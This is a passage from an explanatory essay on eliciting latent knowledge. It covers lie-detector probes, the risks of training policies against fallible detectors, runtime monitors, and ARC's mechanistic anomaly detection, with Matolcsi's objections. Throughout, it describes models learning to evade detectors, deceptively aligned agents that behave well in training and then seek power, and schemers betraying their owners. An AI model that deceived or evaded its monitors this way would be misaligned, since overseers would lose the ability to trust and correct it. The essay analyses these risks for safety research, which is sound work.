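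These models are small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and were trained for at most 200 steps. But the vault's owners reward "safe" much as this training rewards "correct", without requiring proof. An honest policy that protects the diamond only some of the time then competes with a guaranteed reward, and a better reporter helps by making that reward less certain.

Bottman and Oblomkov also fitted a probe for the truth before training and used it only to read the results. In ten logic-puzzle models that had collapsed into bluffing, the probe still ranked true and false cases well, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. But with its original cutoff, it misclassified 55% to 98% of the cases on which the models were bluffing. So a reporter can have an AUC close to 1 and still label most thefts "safe", even when training never rewarded the model for fooling it. Recalibrating the cutoff would fix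 this particular failure if trustworthy labels from the new model were available.

### Different detectors, the same blind spots

Combining several reporters can greatly lower the error rate if their mistakes are independent. If two such reporters each miss one theft in a thousand, only one theft in a million gets past both. The second reporter adds nothing if it misses the same thefts as the first. Several probes did noticeably better than one in the Qwen honesty experiment, but Wehner and Fritz found only marginal gains from combining probes to reduce toxicity.

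Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, compared a wide range of detectors on models with a known fault. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt mentions someone like Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentions someone like Bob. They used easy Alice questions to teach the detectors what normal processing looks like, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob cases among harder questions. This is a small version of ARC's idea to flag cases where a model reaches its answer in an unusual way.

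An earlier version of the task used only the two names, so a detector could succeed by noticing that "Alice" was missing. Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind and kept the test names out of the detectors' training data. Detection became harder on nearly every task.

The best detector averaged an AUC of 0.94 on Mistral but only 0.79 on Llama. It could also use unlabelled examples from the test set, which an owner trying to catch the first theft wouldn't have. On Llama's tasks outside arithmetic, average scores were all below 0.8 and many were close to chance. No detector worked across all the models and tasks. Detectors built on different features and scoring rules also tended to find the same tasks hard, so multiplying their error rates together would probably understate how often they all fail at once.

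These detectors made errors even though nobody was optimizing against them, so an optimizer wouldn't have had to create any. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be useful where the stakes are low, but they think high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

### When a small error rate would be enough

The argument for a worst-case reporter applies only to reporters that make no errors, and all the detectors in these experiments made some. The ones in Cundy and Gleave's table missed between 5% and 43% of lies before training began. The experiments therefore don't test the argument, whether a model learns to get past the detector or becomes honest.

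An experiment could refute the claim that a particular elicitation procedure works in the worst case by producing one clear example of a model that knew about a theft while its own reporter output "safe". That would leave open whether some other procedure works. Developers can learn from the existing experiments what to expect from a procedure that doesn't always work. The outcome depends on how often the procedure errs, how widely training explores, and how close developers keep the policy to an honest starting point.

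But training may not require a perfect reporter. The calculations above start from an error rate measured on ordinary behaviour, before optimization. Suppose the procedure instead guaranteed that, for every model in its class, the rebuilt reporter errs on at most one in a million of *that model's own* actions. Training could then never produce a policy that fools its reporter more often than that. If a type of theft became common because an earlier reporter had missed it, the next reporter would have to catch it to stay within that limit. A policy that ran the vault every night for ten years would have less than a 0.4% chance of even one undetected theft.

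This guarantee would be weaker than one without exceptions but still far stronger than any current detector offers, since it has to hold for every policy that training might reach. It also wouldn't cover a search added after training. If the owners drew a million plans from the finished policy and carried out the one with the highest reward, they could again face a 63% chance of picking an error. To avoid this, they would have to treat the policy and the search as one model and get a reporter whose guarantee covered the plans that the combined system carries out.

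## Reward signal, runtime monitor, or both

Developers who have a detector for harmful behaviour can include its verdicts in the reward or use it only on the finished policy. With a fallible detector they have to choose, because training a policy to pass makes a pass much weaker evidence that the policy is harmless. A worst-case reporter would mostly remove the need to choose. But developers would still need the reporter after training, since a policy can have a perfect record in training and then rob the vault.

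### What a pass is worth

Suppose developers have 1,000 candidate policies and 200 of them are harmful. Their detector never raises a false alarm, but it misses 5% of the harmful policies. All 800 harmless policies and 10 harmful ones pass, so the share of harmful policies falls from 20% to about 1.2%.

That calculation assumes the detector had no influence on how the policies turned out. But the developers may want to repair the 190 expensive policies they just rejected. Suppose they train each one against the detector until it passes. All 1,000 policies now pass, but while some of the 190 have become harmless, others are still harmful and have learned to evade the detector.

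| Share of the 190 that learn to evade | Harmful policies among the 1,000 that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| 10% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 10.5% |
| All | 20% |

Repairing the rejects gives a cleaner batch than discarding them only if fewer than about 1.2% of them learn to evade the detector. Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiments produced models ranging from mostly honest to nearly always lying, so the developers can't assume they are in the top row. They also can't use the detector's results to find out which row they are in, because every policy passes in every row.

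Discarding a policy and training another from a new random starting point doesn't have this problem. Each new policy that passes still has a 1.2% chance of being harmful, however many failed before it. But if the developers adjust the training recipe after each failure and keep whatever adjustments lead to a pass, they are optimizing against the detector by hand, even if they never use its score in a reward.

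Filtering also works badly when almost all the policies are harmful to begin with, and developers in that position need to improve training rather than the filter. If 990 of the 1,000 policies were harmful, about 50 of them would pass along with the 10 harmless ones, so 83% of the passing policies would be harmful.

They could compromise by training against one detector and holding another in reserve. Say half of the repaired policies learn to evade the first detector, which leaves 105 harmful policies out of 1,000. A reserve detector that misses 20% of those would let 21 through, and 2.3% of the final batch would be harmful. This depends on the two detectors having different blind spots, but Johnston and colleagues found that quite different detectors tended to struggle with the same tasks.

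Developers could train against a true worst-case reporter and trust its reports as much afterward as before, provided they rebuild it and the policies stay in the class it covers.

Even so, they might have a reason to keep an honest reporter out of the reward. In the control-panel example, including one favoured a policy that had no information about the robberies. Used only as a monitor, the same reporter would have reported a theft on one night in five.

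### A correct reward and a dangerous policy

Suppose ignorance isn't a problem and the reporter makes the reward correct on every training night. Christiano and colleagues warn that even a perfect implementation of their plan might produce a policy that behaves well in training "but catastrophically when deployed". Their example is a deceptively aligned agent, which earns reward in training to serve its own purposes, then seeks power once it is in use.

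One policy might always guard the diamond, while another guards it unless the owners are abroad and the alarm company is on strike. If that combination never occurs in training, both policies earn the same reward every training night. A more accurate reward can't separate them, because they behave identically in training and the reward already scores that behavior correctly.

This is the problem of the direct translator and the human simulator, applied to actions instead of answers. Christiano and colleagues see the same parallel. In both cases something other than the loss has to favor the honest candidate, so they expect techniques that solve ELK to help against deceptive agents too. They also suggest avoiding the agent altogether by searching for its knowledge in a form people can use, as in the plan for Cakey. Both ideas are only hopes so far, but neither relies on the reward.

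Writers on the forum LessWrong have disagreed about how much a correct reward matters. *Article review discovering latent knowledge Burns Ye et al* argued that nobody can simply train an AI to report its beliefs, because the reward would have to depend on whether the report was accurate, which is what people are trying to find out. A commenter strongly disagreed that such a reward is "necessary or sufficient to solve ELK". The commenter thought that occasionally rewarding truthful answers might well be enough to produce a model that reports its beliefs accurately, and that making the reward correct in every training situation is a distraction.

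The commenter's reasoning is about how updates work in PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO strengthens an action according to its advantage, which is roughly

*r* + *V*(next state) − *V*(current state),

where *r* is the immediate reward and *V* is a learned estimate of the reward still to come. If rewards are rare, *r* is usually 0 and most updates come from the estimates. The part that makes the estimates is usually a small addition to the same network. So reward changes a policy by reinforcing certain computations inside it, and one can't assume that the policy will end up exploiting every mistake in the reward.

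The mechanism is real, but it doesn't remove the pressure. Suppose a night has three steps, the estimates before them are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, and a reward of 1 comes at the end. The advantages are −0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to 0.2, the reward minus the first estimate. The later estimates affect how that total is divided among the steps, but not the total itself. If a trick that earns undeserved reward keeps turning up during training, training will still tend to reinforce it.

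The commenter and ARC agree that a correct reward is not sufficient, since a policy can be dangerous despite one. Some experimental evidence supports the commenter's view that a correct reward is not necessary. Cundy and Gleave's model stayed mostly honest even though the detector missed one lie in twenty and training rewarded the missed lies. But knowing that a model might learn honesty from a flawed reward doesn't help somebody who wants a guarantee. The commenter anticipates this objection and doubts that a correct reward would provide a guarantee either.

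Developers could use adversarial training to try to expose the dangerous policy before deploying it. To avoid staging a real robbery, they could have a second model forecast what the policy would do in a risky situation, and penalize the policy for any bad behaviour in the forecast. But if the second model internally predicts that the policy will steal and outputs a forecast that looks fine, the policy isn't penalized. So the developers need a way to get the second model's actual prediction, which is the ELK problem again.

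Attaching a reporter to the policy doesn't fully replace the forecast. The guarantee covers only what the policy knows, and the policy may not know in advance what it would do if the owners went abroad during a strike. If that happens, though, the policy has to work out what to do, and a reporter running at the time can read the result.

### What a runtime check has to do

ARC's limit on running time suits a runtime check, because it lets the owners hold back a proposed action, ask about its consequences, and release it only if the answer is acceptable. If the trapdoor has to open within five seconds, and the policy takes one second to choose an action and the reporter another tenth of a second to answer, there is time for the check but not for a person to spend ten minutes reviewing the plan.

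If a system must never take a catastrophic action, its owners need an answer before it acts. In training, they can score a simulated theft an hour later without any loss. The owners also have to ask what the actions so far are leading to, early enough to stop the final action. A policy could order a van on Monday, change a lock on Tuesday and open the door on Wednesday, and the van order alone wouldn't be alarming.

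The wording of the question also matters. The reviewer thought an honest answer to "are you planning to kill us?" would go a long way. A commenter on the review post pointed out that this question misses harm the AI causes without planning to, as when people step on insects. Asking whether anyone will be hurt if the action goes ahead would also catch harm that the policy foresees but isn't aiming at, though it would still miss harm the policy doesn't foresee.

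The check also has to work on unfamiliar inputs, because a deceptive policy has the most reason to misbehave in situations that never came up in training. The reporter is trained too, so its behaviour could also change in those situations unless its guarantee holds without exception.

False alarms also make a runtime monitor laborious to operate. If a system takes 100,000 actions a day and the monitor raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them, investigating those 100 alarms at half an hour each takes 50 hours of work every day, and the operators will probably turn the sensitivity down. Running the reporter after training takes less work in one respect, because a policy whose parameters no longer change needs only one reporter. That advantage disappears if the policy keeps learning in use or stores notes that affect what it does later.

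Finally, stopping the action has to be safer than letting it happen. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* notes that a temporary shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe, and that people might be unable to supervise the system properly even after an alarm. If the SmartVault stops halfway through a robbery, the robber gets the diamond. The owners need a simple fallback, perhaps a steel shutter, that protects the diamond adequately while the policy is shut down.

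### A reliable detector that is too slow

*Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), recommends a sequence of critical posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, Matolcsi (2025) discusses how ARC often simplified its work by assuming that somebody already has a reliable catastrophe detector. If the detector ran as fast as the policy, its owners could just use it to block bad actions and nothing would be left to solve, so ARC assumed it was far too slow to run every time.

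Such a detector is conceivable, since a weaker model that people trust might be able to judge a stronger model's actions if it could reason about each one at great length. ARC thought somebody might build one, but mainly wanted the assumption as a stepping stone.

If the detector takes 10,000 times as long as the policy, and the policy takes a second per decision, each verdict takes nearly three hours. That could be acceptable for scoring a selection of plans in training, but it's too slow for deciding whether to open a trapdoor. The owners could check one action in 10,000 after the fact, which would double their computing bill. If the policy only ever took one terrible action, they would have a 0.01% chance of checking it, and even then the verdict would come too late.

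A slow, reliable detector is therefore better suited to setting the reward, and a fast, fallible one to monitoring during deployment. Neither reliably catches the policy that waits for the strike, because the slow detector can't evaluate that night's events in time and the fast one may get them wrong.

ARC hoped to derive a fast check from the slow one. Researchers would treat the policy and the detector as a single large model and look for an explanation of why it so rarely outputs "catastrophic". They would then work backwards through the detector to find which parts of the policy's computation matter for that result, and monitor those parts directly.

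Matolcsi says that ARC had no actual plan for working backwards. He also worried that a search that rewards deep explanations could use up its budget finding theories the model itself doesn't know. For example, a model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. The search could then rediscover Newton's theory of gravity and never get to the part where the model decides to deceive people.

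In a 2026 reply under the piece, someone who had returned to ARC says that the plan no longer involves choosing what to explain. ARC now wants to learn a single explanation of the whole model during training, and for a trillion-parameter network that explanation would have roughly a trillion parameters. ARC would then spend extra computation on particular questions as they came up. This answers the worry about wasted effort by setting a much larger goal, which the commenter admits makes the agenda look more ambitious. Michael Winer of ARC likewise writes that much of what ARC now considers central is missing from Matolcsi's posts.

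### Looking for an unusual reason

After the ELK report, ARC put most of its effort into mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to recognize tampering without ever translating the model's beliefs. It would work in roughly four steps:

1. Collect many situations in which the diamond appears on camera and people are confident that it really was there.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's own parameters and the inputs, of why it predicts footage of a diamond in those situations.
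3. When the model predicts such footage for a new plan, test whether the same explanation still accounts for it.
4. If it doesn't, reject the plan or raise an alarm.

The method relies on a picture of an undisturbed diamond being a very specific prediction. Millions of pixels have to fit together, different cameras have to agree, and the diamond has to look the same from one moment to the next. Usually that happens because light keeps bouncing off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the robber chose a good fake. The explanation would be different even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. Diamonds normally stay put because small disturbances don't move their atoms, whereas the swap is an enormous disturbance that somebody arranged to leave no trace.

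The Alignment Research Center distinguishes this from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for strange inputs. A model can process a strange input in its usual way, or an ordinary-looking input in a new way.

In practice the diamond would appear on camera for many reasons, and a few bad ones might be in the training data. ARC therefore picks a small number ε larger than the total share of bad reasons. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training cases might be the complete set of good ones. If even one of these sets doesn't account for the new case, the method treats the case as suspicious.

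Suppose the reasons in the training data are these:

| Why the diamond appears on camera | Share of training cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 70% |
| A locked door stops the robber | 25% |
| The trapdoor catches the robber | 4.9% |
| A fault replays old footage | 0.1% |

With ε at 1%, the fault is the only reason a set can leave out. A new night passes the test if the trapdoor works, but fails if the footage is old. With ε at 5%, a set can leave out the trapdoor as well, so the method flags a good defence. ARC gives an extreme case in which a billion equally common mechanisms keep the diamond in view and ε is one in a billion. Any of the billion could then be the bad one, so every ordinary night looks suspicious. ARC considers errors of this kind mild and manageable.

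It gives more weight to false alarms about new situations. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the training data, stopping a robber is a new reason for the diamond to be there, and the method may flag a clever defence just as it would flag a faked picture.

One way round this uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a defence works, the camera and the plate both look normal because the diamond is there, but when a robber fakes both, each looks normal for a separate reason. ARC would look for an explanation that accounts for each reading separately but for as little as possible of their agreement. Such an explanation exists after a double fake, because tampering with the camera explains the picture and tampering with the plate explains the weight. After a successful defence, any explanation of either reading has to include the diamond's presence, which also explains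 the agreement. Whether this works depends on what counts as an explanation, and ARC mostly set the approach aside until it had a definition.

ARC also hoped to catch deceptive agents this way. In its example, a model trained to predict video has a hidden goal of making as many paperclips as possible. During training, it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive, so its predictions depend on what it believes about the world. In deployment, it starts making false predictions based on what would help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours use the same parts of the model, but a good enough explanation might distinguish them. People could then shut the system down and retrain it on the case that raised the alarm.

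### Matolcsi's doubts

Matolcsi accepts that everyone at ARC expected some false alarms, but he expects far more of them than his colleagues did. He imagines a robber who sends a swarm of tiny robots to carry off the diamond, and an AI that builds its own swarm and shoots them down, so that the diamond drops back into place. He can't see how to define "normal" so that it includes this case but excludes a faked picture. His colleagues thought only outlandish events like this would cause trouble, while he suspects that a slightly different drill might be enough. He says the disagreement is hard to settle when nobody has an algorithm to try.

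His other main objection is about schemers. If "acting for the usual reason" is defined narrowly, there will be constant false alarms. If it's defined broadly, it will include a schemer betraying its owners, because the schemer does that for the same reason it behaved well in training, which is to eventually gain power. The schemer may even have done small harmful things in training that nobody noticed, in which case harmful acts would already count as normal.

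A more detailed explanation might avoid this problem. "It did what served its goals" is true of both periods, but it leaves out why good behaviour served those goals in training and betrayal serves them now. A full account would have to mention the schemer's new belief that it can get away with betrayal. The method therefore needs explanations detailed enough to include that belief, but not so detailed that every new drill counts as a new reason, and it isn't obvious that any level of detail meets both requirements.

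Matolcsi also describes a later idea for telling tampering from honest novelty, which relies on the fact that incomplete tampering can make the cameras inconsistent. If the AI carries out only half of an honest defence, the diamond may be gone, but all the cameras will show that it's gone. If it carries out half of a tampering plan, one camera may show the diamond and another an empty pedestal. Developers could therefore remove some of the proposed actions, use a predictor to work out what the cameras would show, and reject the plan if the pictures no longer match.

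He likes the idea but lists several problems. A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion subsets, though he expects a clever search could handle that. An AI that hires people to do the tampering might succeed or fail as a whole, leaving no partial tampering to detect. And if the robber is trying to fake the cameras, an honest AI has to defend every one of them. Removing half its actions lets the robber fake half the cameras, so the pictures no longer match and the honest plan looks like tampering. ARC had no solution to that last problem when he wrote.

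### How far to keep the monitor from training

Developers have no worst-case reporter and no working anomaly detector, so they have to use fallible tools and decide how much to expose these tools to training. The degree of exposure depends on what training can change to get a better score.

| Arrangement | What training can change to get a better score |
|---|---|
| The optimizer works out how each activation affects the detector | The internal representation, directly |
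| The detector's score is a plain reward | The representation and the behaviour, by trial and error |
| A frozen copy of the model reads the policy's text and the detector reads the copy | Only the text |
| The detector reads a separate predictor that the reward never updates | Only the choice of plans |
| The detector monitors the finished policy | Nothing, unless its alarms lead to more training |

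The probe experiments fit the upper part of this table fairly well. Passing gradients through a harmfulness probe ruined the probe within 50 updates, while Prasad and colleagues reduced hallucinations by having their probes read a frozen copy of the model. The original SmartVault has a separate predictor, which would be hard to set up in today's language models.

The condition in the last row is easy to break. ARC suggests retraining a system on whatever raised the alarm, which would connect the monitor to training. This does little damage if people work out what the system should have done and train it to do that, but training until the alarm stops rewards the system for not setting it off. Developers who compare ten versions of a model and release the one with the fewest alarms also select against the monitor, though much more weakly than thousands of training updates would.

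Developers face the same choice with a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They can show the reasoning to a monitor but hide it from the graders that set the reward, so that the model isn't rewarded just for writing innocent-looking reasoning. The separation is only partial because the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training on the answers can change how it reasons.

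Laboratories are also building tools that read activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), from Anthropic, introduced a method for describing a model's activations in ordinary language. The method is unsupervised, so nobody has to supply the correct descriptions. That avoids one problem in ELK, since human labels make the human simulator look good. But an autoencoder normally learns by compressing its input and then reconstructing it, and a good reconstruction shows only that the information is somewhere in the words. A person reading them could still take them to mean something else. Rewarding a model for activations with reassuring descriptions would make that more likely.
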